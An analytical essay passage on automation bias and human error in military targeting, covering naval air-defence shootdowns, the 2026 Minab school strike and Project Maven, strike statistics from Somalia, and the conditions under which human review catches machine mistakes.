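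Investigators still held the captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they judged the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information the captain had. The crew had "multiple data points" indicating friendly aircraft, according to The Washington Times. Others in the carrier's strike group also had time to intervene. At 11:25 a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had called a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Investigators also concluded that the admiral should have stopped the attack on the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic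 night*.

The ship and the air wing barely knew how the other operated. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. One official on the staff complained that joint training had meant working down a list, with no chance to repeat anything that went wrong.

### Two doctrines for similar machines

Aegis and Patriot offer their operators much the same modes, which Kahn and colleagues set out side by side. With either system, operators can identify each track themselves or let the software do it. They can have the software pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The services differ in how they tell their operators to use these options.

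In 2003 the Army tended to rely on the automated system, while the Navy tends to rely more on people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may not be working properly.

The warning about faulty equipment looks like a good defence against automation bias, but sailors can heed it and still fire on a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. If time is short and no correct reply arrives, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The instruction predates the Gettysburg shootdown by 33 years and may no longer be in force, but it shows that favouring human judgement does not necessarily mean holding fire.

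Checking one person's report against others' also works only if they reach their conclusions independently. On Vincennes, three other crew members supported the petty officer who reported a descent, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view on their own. They shared voice circuits, and an excited report can turn one misreading into four apparently matching observations, much as a fused display can count one video several times.

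These cases are not enough to determine which doctrine is safer. A comparison would require knowing how many aircraft each service's crews correctly left alone, and the two services work in different conditions. For example, a Patriot crew waiting for ballistic missiles has good reasons to let the machine act first that a cruiser crew near an airport does not have.

### What "human error" covers

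The Patriot shootdowns come closest to automation bias, since the operators made commission errors. But the Tornado's crew died partly because the battery had been sent to war without its communications equipment and with an instruction to favour the automatic mode. Since the operators had that instruction, they were acting more from obedience than from bias.

Vincennes is the case in which people disregarded good data. The captain's adviser listened to colleagues instead of looking at the readout, which is different from algorithm aversion. The false belief that the aircraft was an F-14, which shaped what followed, came from the operator's IFF unit. Anyone who cites Vincennes as proof that crews should defer to their machines therefore has to explain whether they mean the main computer or the IFF unit.

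The Gettysburg case involved both human and system error. The crew read too much into the lack of output from a broken system, and they also missed evidence that was available to them. Calling the first mistake automation bias is a little unfair to sailors who had not been told about the fault, but fairer to the ship's leaders, who had weeks of failures to learn from.

In the two naval cases, people were blamed early on. Time summed up the leaked findings on Vincennes in the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the design was good. In the same report, he asked the Navy to look at putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF unit follow the track an operator had selected. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the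 defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays. A different operator using the same equipment could have picked up the same stray signal.

The Navy's handling of Gettysburg follows the same pattern. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion, and sailors who failed to challenge a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Yet a senior officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. Another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

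The software fault does not fully excuse the crew. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and if the problem was as widespread as the officer said, many of them had it without shooting down a friendly jet. So the training and the missed warnings mattered too. But replacing the captain, who left the ship a few weeks later, did not fix the software on the other ships.

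## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, because a target record still listed it as part of a naval base about ten years after a wall was built between them. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and no sensor is known to have failed.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. No American targeting error this century has killed more children. The exact toll is uncertain. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, but Amnesty International could not inspect the site or confirm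 any figure independently (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026).

Anyone can check the satellite images of the building and the video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door. But almost everything known about the decisions inside the American military comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and newspapers. Some took part in the Pentagon's investigation, which makes them well informed, but they may also have had an interest in who was blamed.

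### A school on a former base

The school stands next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound used by a missile brigade of the Guard's navy. In 2013 the school building was still inside the compound. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. According to the Bloomberg investigation, the work was finished no later than 2017. In later images, The New York Times (2026) found three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The watchtowers near the building were gone.

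A wall by itself proves little, since military bases also have internal walls. A reviewer who saw only a recent photograph might not have noticed that anything had changed. The painted playground was a much better clue. The school had also been online for years, and *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by Aaj News, describes its website as vivid.

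Reuters also found that the school and at least six buildings in the compound were the only places struck within 5 kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. That makes a stray missile or a general bombardment of the town unlikely.

### Why the record stayed the same

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war. According to the New York Times, the DIA had concentrated more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

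In 2019 an analyst noted in a digital tool that the site had changed. The tool had no link to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who used that database to choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Bloomberg story, describes the main database as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts looked at the building several times, but nobody updated its entry in the database.

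The wording of the 2019 note is not public. Officials cited by Bloomberg described remarks about modifications to the site, whereas Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which follows a CNN report, implies that the analyst had recognised a school. The difference matters because a note about a new wall would have justified only another look at the site, while identifying a school would have justified taking the building off the target list.

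Accounts also differ on what the Americans thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, and another said the targets in the same area included an arms depot. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a Revolutionary Guard facility. These descriptions could all fit one badly labelled site. But a report by United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. If so, the old record was not the only reason for the strike.

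### How the school reached the first day's list

In late February the Trump administration wanted an assault that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority for Centcom. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification. The system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day, people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg.

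Those accounts do not explain how Maven ranked its targets, but an old label could plausibly have raised the school's rank. If commanders want to hit the enemy's navy first, a program that ranks targets by importance will put a "naval facility" near the top, which would be correct if the label were. Any estimate of civilian deaths based on that label would also have been wrong.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, which included checking how each target served the operation's aims. In Maven, much of that work took several minutes, according to people involved in the investigation. That figure is for preparing lists, and nobody has said publicly how long anyone spent on the evidence about Minab.

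It is also unclear whether the site was vetted, which means that intelligence agencies check the information behind a target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional under current doctrine, though a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that targets from older war plans may not have been vetted again.

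Teams that work to prevent civilian harm might also have looked at the school, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90 per cent. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Before an attack, they map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once did this work. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though Centcom later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

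No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials cited by Bloomberg attributed this to the staff cuts and to a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. The review was not required, although it had become routine. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

### A warning people expected and a warning they had

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such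 tools differently from how the contract describes them.

If the officials are right, the staff made an omission error. Maven apparently could not flag old records, so the lack of an alert was no evidence that a record was current.

CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's account from three anonymous sources, who said that the Pentagon's systems did carry alerts that old target information needed checking, but senior commanders set them aside. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. On this account, the commanders knowingly took a risk by overriding a correct warning, rather than relying on a system that gave them none.

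Both accounts can be true because they concern different people. Staff working in Maven may never have seen the warnings in the databases behind it, and neither account establishes whether those warnings appeared on Maven's screens. If they did not, transferring the data into Maven removed the alert its users were counting on.

A warning about a record's age is also easy to dismiss when most records are old. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, because analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets carried such a warning and that five of those 600 were civilian buildings. A commander who ignored every warning would be right about 99 per cent of the flagged targets.

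But with the same invented numbers, checking the sites seems feasible. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, 600 sites would take 300 hours, or ten hours for a team of 30. The DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at each major command, according to The New York Times. Those analysts had other urgent work, and some targets would have become less valuable once the war began and people left them. Even so, commanders could have delayed strikes on the unchecked sites until the second or third day.

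### People or software

In March 2026, before most of these details came out, the usual explanation was a simpler one, human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the people who compile target lists. The compound had probably been on such a list for years, and the analysts had missed both the changes in the images and the public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI was unlikely to make this error, since software can compare images pixel by pixel and search the internet. Officials also told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology.

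An earlier strike that involved no AI best supports this reading. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some staff apparently assumed at Minab that a program had done so.

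The later accounts weaken Albergotti's conclusion without overturning it. People wrote the record, failed to update it and approved the strike. But the officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes, and they had better access to the evidence than most of the sources quoted in March. The fact that software could have spotted the school is also a weak defence of the software in use, which had data on the site and is not known to have flagged a problem. Albergotti himself notes that the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, so nobody may have used it to re-check a building already on the list.

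Palantir has since given Maven functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, or facts that would rule the target out. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies, but there are no figures for how many bad records they miss or how often they wrongly flag good ones. A program that checked only the main database would have found nothing wrong with the Minab entry, because the 2019 note was kept elsewhere. Targeting experts have proposed an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would be more useful here because it would not depend on the military's own records. Either kind of check could also lead staff to check less themselves.

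### What would have stopped it

Correcting the record would have been the surest way to prevent the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. An analyst had noticed a difference in 2019, and the information only needed to reach the right entry. A link between the two systems might have carried it there, but somebody would still have had to read the note and change the classification. Commanders willing to override a warning that a record was old might also have overridden a note about a wall, though they would have found it much harder to override a record that identified the building as a school.

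Slower planning would not have been enough, because the record had been wrong for about a decade and reviews had not corrected it, even without the pressure of a war for most of that time. Planning without Maven would not have corrected it either, although a staff working by hand might have had to choose fewer targets for the first day and might have left the school off the list for that reason.

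A restored civilian-harm team would have had a better chance, because its members would have been looking for civilians rather than for reasons to strike. But with 1,000 targets, each of ten people would have had 100 sites to examine, which is about 50 hours of work at half an hour per site. They would have had to start early or pick out the doubtful cases, and Centcom would have had to let them take part.

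In February, commanders could have treated the age warnings as binding, so that nobody could approve a building as a target until an analyst had compared recent images with old ones and looked the building up in public sources. This would probably have stopped the strike, given how much evidence there was to find. It would have required no new software or database repairs. It would have taken time in the opening days of the war, and by CNN's account, the commanders had already decided not to take that time.

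That decision does not excuse the others. The DIA and Centcom's intelligence staff had years to correct the entry, and whoever led Maven's users to expect a check that it did not perform gave them less reason to do one by hand. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do the job.

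### The UN finding and the unpublished report

On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and showed no sign of military use. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story published by Gulf News, reports that the experts regarded the school building as the intended point of impact. *UN Report* (2026), an article on Antiwar.com, says that the United States targeted the school intentionally, which here means that the missiles were aimed at that building. The mission did not find that the Americans knew there were children inside.

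Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. The mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so and had acted recklessly, not just negligently, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". CNN's account of the ignored warnings supports that conclusion more strongly than Bloomberg's account of misplaced trust in Maven does. A commander who approves a target after an explicit warning takes a known risk, whereas an analyst who wrongly believes that the software has checked the target may be careless without being reckless. But the Pentagon's findings were not public, and the mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than a criminal court would need to convict anyone.

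The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, the mission's parent body, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the remarks Gulf News reported, neither addressed whether anyone had verified the target. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran for the strike, told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

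According to Michigan Public (2026), the Pentagon's first review pointed to American responsibility within a week of the strike, and in March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who launched the missiles. An officer from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted the findings to Centcom in April. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites three anonymous sources who said leaders never ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several organisations.

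Cohen's sources also said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. Such secrecy may protect an investigation, but it also keeps the lessons from people who are still choosing targets.

In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, in The Straits Times. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The report was still unpublished in early December, after the elections. The Pentagon also has not said who approved the school as a target.

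## Does machine error replace human error, or add to it?

The Minab strike began with a human error, an outdated record, which software then carried onto a target list. Supporters of military AI argue that better software would remove far more errors than it passes on. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People misidentify targets, especially under stress.
2. Machines avoid some of these mistakes.
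3. Human reviewers catch most of the mistakes that machines still make.
4. So fewer strikes hit the wrong target.

Critics reply that a machine repeats its mistakes across many cases, that human reviewers rely on the same data as the machine, and that speed increases the number of strikes. Both sides could be partly right, since software that makes fewer mistakes per target can still cause more wrong strikes if it produces enough targets.

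### How often people get it wrong

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes a detailed case against human judgement in combat. He is defending autonomous weapons, but much of what he writes about human error also applies to a targeting staff. He argues that critics compare machines with a nonexistent ideal soldier who sees accurately and thinks clearly under fire.

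Heller discusses a soldier who comes across children playing with realistic toy guns. To spare them, the soldier has to read their mother's expression as fear, not anger, see that the children are playing, conclude that they are not fighters, and lower the gun instead of firing by reflex. Suppose a frightened soldier who has not slept gets each step right nine times in ten. The chance of getting all four right is then only about two in three.

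Some of Heller's evidence comes from air defence. In a 1993 study, Bruce Perrin and colleagues asked trained naval officers to judge how threatening incoming aircraft were in six simulated scenarios. The officers ignored base rates and the reliability of their sources, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

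Misidentification also causes a large share of civilian deaths. Heller cites one estimate that it accounts for 70 per cent of them in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it accounts for half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that also put the share in Afghanistan at half.

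These figures support the first step of the argument, but they also show the limits of better identification. If software halved the number of misidentifications and nothing else changed, civilian deaths would fall by 25 to 35 per cent. An increase of a third to a half in the number of strikes would cancel out that reduction.

There is also no clean record of purely human error to compare with. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) opens with three American attacks that officials attributed to mistake or accident, including the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 staff and patients. Yet even the Kunduz attack happened partly because a list of protected sites failed to load.

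### What software avoids and what it repeats

Software does not get tired or angry, and it can apply a base rate correctly if somebody supplies one. Heller concedes that these advantages do not show that machines follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or ever will. Software can also fail for reasons unrelated to fatigue or anger, as when the Patriot's computer at Dhahran searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

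Project Maven's first recognition models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Newer models are better, but an enemy can still hide from them. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

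Human and machine errors are also distributed differently. Suppose 20 analysts working separately classify 50 police stations, each of which has a one-in-five chance of being mistaken for a barracks. The analysts will get about ten wrong, and their disagreements may alert a supervisor. A program that has learned to treat police stations as barracks will get all 50 wrong, with no disagreement to alert anyone. Correcting the program is easier than retraining 20 people, but somebody has to check its results to find the error, and Abraham's sources said this often did not happen in Gaza.

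It can be hard to decide whose mistake a case illustrates. Heller cites the Vincennes shootdown as an example of too little trust in a machine, and Crootof cites it as an example of too much. Each view has some support, because the crew disregarded a correct altitude and believed a stray identification signal.

### What reviewers can still catch

Heller himself rejects the claim that reviewers will catch the remaining errors. He argues that automation bias may be incurable, and that combat between machines will become too fast for anyone to supervise. He writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to following the laws of war.

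He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People choose a lawful target or type of target and confirm that the weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers could. They do this before a battle, when they have time to think and are not under fire.

The analysts and engineers behind the errors at Minab and in Gaza had time and were not under fire. The analysts still left the Minab record unchanged for ten years, and the engineers still counted civil-defence workers as militants. Certification might have exposed the engineers' choice if the testers had used independent evidence of who was a militant. It would probably have missed the Minab record, because a program can pass every test and still receive a wrong entry from a database. Heller's alternative therefore deals with the stress of combat better than it deals with bad data.

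Bad data is also the kind of error reviewers are least able to catch, because they often rely on the same records as the software. Talbert (2026) adds in *The Triage Trap* that reviewers cannot reconsider an option the software has filtered out. Talbert, a US Army reserve officer and data scientist, treats this as a separate problem from automation bias. If a screen shows one building as the best target and omits the evidence that it is a clinic, even a sceptical reviewer has little basis for questioning the choice.

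People can still catch a machine's error when they have another source. Talbert describes an exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras missed a person leaving by a side exit, because a lowered head and a simple disguise did not match what it had learned. An analyst found the error only because another sensor later suggested that the person had left and the original video was available to check. The analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person by an uneven walk.

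### When fewer mistakes lead to more wrong strikes

Whether software reduces wrong strikes depends on three numbers:

wrong strikes = targets proposed × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

In a hypothetical example, staff working by hand propose 100 targets. Ten per cent are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. A faster system proposes 1,000 targets and gets only 5 per cent wrong, but reviewers have less time for each target and catch 40 per cent of the errors. The last column shows the same system with reviewers who still catch 80 per cent.

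| | By hand | Faster system, weaker review | Faster system, equally good review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong targets | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong targets caught | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong strikes | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong strikes per 100 targets proposed | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The faster system makes half as many mistakes per target, but with weaker review the rate of wrong strikes rises from 2 to 3 per cent. If review stays as good, the rate falls to 1 per cent, but the number of wrong strikes rises from two to ten because there are ten times as many targets. Reviewers would have to catch 60 per cent of the wrong targets to keep the rate at 2 per cent, and 96 per cent to keep the number of wrong strikes at two.

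Which of these matters more depends on what the force would have done without the software. If it would have attacked all 1,000 targets by hand, it would have made 20 wrong strikes, so the faster system with good review results in ten fewer. If it would have stopped at 100 targets, it would have made two wrong strikes, so the same system results in eight more.

Faster systems probably do add strikes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a Bloomberg interview replayed on Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the Iran war, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 40 hours a week, each target took an average of 2.4 minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, but his claim shows what the company is offering.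 Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days in Iran, more than in the first six months of bombing the Islamic State. Hehir works for a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons. Many of these targets would have been on a list in any war with Iran, so the software cannot account for the whole difference.

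More strikes can also kill more civilians even without any mistakes. Hehir points out that the law weighs civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, so 1,000 strikes could each be lawful and together kill thousands of people. Heller concedes a similar point about whole wars. Voters in democracies are less willing to support a war that kills many civilians, so weapons that kill fewer per strike may make it easier to start a war.

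A military could easily count the targets its software proposes. To find the share that are wrong, it would have to investigate a random sample, using evidence the software had not used. To find the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch, it would need some targets already known to be wrong, because approval records don't show errors that everybody misses. It would also have to estimate how many targets it would have attacked without the software, and how many people each wrong strike harmed. None of these figures appears to be public for Maven.

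### Somalia before and after Maven

The nearest thing to a before-and-after test is a study that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military brought Maven to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and the study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars had been building its record of American attacks from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and internal documents that journalists had obtained (The Intercept, 2020).

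The main figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises the study:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes, and about 19 to a higher average per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from roughly 9 out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, a difference that could easily be chance.

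The military built Maven partly to find more targets, so Maven may have led to more strikes. But the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The War Horse reports that in 2016 the Obama administration began allowing airstrikes to protect American and African troops, so the military no longer had to show an immediate threat to an American. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

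Later strike counts suggest that policy affected the number of strikes more than software did. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term but only 51 in Biden's four years, even though the military was using Maven more widely around the world by then. Strikes then rose to at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. If having Maven were enough to increase strikes, the number should not have fallen so far under Biden.

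Maven may also have affected few of the early strikes. Analysts in the Somalia trial that Manson described soon stopped using it, and the study cannot show how many later strikes Maven contributed to.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, based on reports it considers at least fair, whereas the US military confirms five. The study counts 104 deaths over two periods totaling only four years, so it probably also includes some weaker reports. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion but do not show that Maven increased harm.

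### The vehicle at Barisha

One strike shows how software can add to human error. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends when helicopters attacked their vehicle. Barakat told NPR, the American public radio network, that the attack blew off his right arm and killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo.

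Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected the vehicle after the military's human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and Barisha would count as a success in a tally of objects that Maven finds and people miss. The mistake was to treat the people in the vehicle as a threat, and nothing in the published account suggests that Maven made that judgement. Without the detection, though, the commander might never have had to make it. The software corrected one human error, the failure to see the vehicle, but made a worse one possible. Had the vehicle been carrying fighters to the compound, the same detection might have saved American soldiers,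 which is why commanders want such software.

### Evidence that AI has protected civilians

Software could plausibly protect civilians, for instance by detecting a playground that an analyst overlooked. Crootof reports that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which was scrapped under Hegseth, included instructions to use AI for this purpose. No published results show how many deaths the AI tools prevented, if anyone used them.

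Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its quoted reply contains no figures. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at Centcom, said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites reports of up to three civilian deaths, and the military admitted one.

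Three deaths for 85 targets is about one-fifteenth of the average per strike in Somalia after Maven's arrival. But the targets included militia command centres and rocket launchers, and nobody has shown how many civilians would have died if analysts had chosen the targets without Maven. The strikes also reportedly killed up to five medical workers, whom the laws of war protect. Neither these strikes nor the Somalia figures are strong evidence for or against AI.

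Longer trends do not support the optimists either. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation found that 2.3 civilians were killed for every combatant in the first months of Trump's second term, the highest ratio under any president it examined. Maven was in much wider use by then, but the investigation linked the deaths to the rules on approving strikes and the level of harm commanders may accept, not to software.

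### Strikes that nobody labelled

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was the civilian whose death the military admitted after the February 2024 strikes. He was standing a few metres from a parked car when the Americans hit it. A Centcom spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was no indication of AI use at any point in the targeting, but then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Without a record of whether AI was used, the first statement is weak evidence that it was not. Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

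Without such records, very different situations produce the same statistics. Suppose that half of 1,000 strikes used AI and that 75 of the 1,000 hit the wrong target. The error rate could be 10 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, the reverse, or 7.5 per cent for both, and a more careful count of the dead would not show which.

Labelling strikes now by whether Maven supported them may come too late for a simple comparison. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The few strikes made without it were probably unusual in other ways too. Researchers could have learned more if the military had introduced Maven in some units before others, under the same rules, and recorded the results.

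A useful record would also specify what the software did. A box marked "AI used" would not distinguish detecting a vehicle at Barisha from placing an old record on a list at Minab. The record should include targets that staff rejected, too. If a program helps an analyst recognize that a supposed depot is a school, no strike takes place, and a count of strikes misses the benefit. Poor records can therefore hide AI's benefits as well as its harms.

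Keeping them should be feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has already created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The military could copy that disclosure into the target folder and keep it there after the strike.

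## Human review as a safeguard: design, training and legal duty

A person reviewing a strike can catch a mistake only if the review is independent. The reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it and the authority to refuse the target. A note in the target folder that someone approved the strike does not show that these conditions were met.

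A human can approve a target even when none of these conditions is met. For example, a lieutenant on a night shift might see a building labelled "depot" with a confidence of 94 per cent, and nothing else on the screen except a summary written by the same software. The lieutenant has 20 seconds, has no training in reading satellite images, and knows that the colonel wants 50 more targets by morning. If the lieutenant clicks "approve", the system records this as a human decision.

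Being weak on just one condition can do most of the damage. Suppose the other evidence would expose 80 per cent of the system's mistakes, but the reviewer has time to look at it in only half the cases. The reviewer understands what it shows 90 per cent of the time, and superiors accept 90 per cent of refusals. The share of mistakes that the review stops is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32

Perfect training would raise this figure from 32 to 36 per cent, while enough time for every case would raise it to 65 per cent. Without separate evidence, it would be zero, however skilled the reviewer. A force therefore gains most by first addressing its own reviewers' greatest shortfall.

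Keeping sources of evidence separate is getting harder. The ICRC warns that one complex system may combine several analyses that people used to do separately, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust the system. It recommends designs that let users check the output against another source.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions, even when they are specialists who can examine the evidence directly. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 45 per cent.

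Authority depends partly on rank and partly on what people expect to happen if they object. The legal scholar Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that officers in a strict hierarchy may hesitate to contradict an expensive machine. Coco's counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an apparent American missile attack to be a false alarm. Petrov's post gave him the authority to report the warning as false, and he later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles than the handful on the screen.

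### What experiments show about the proposed measures

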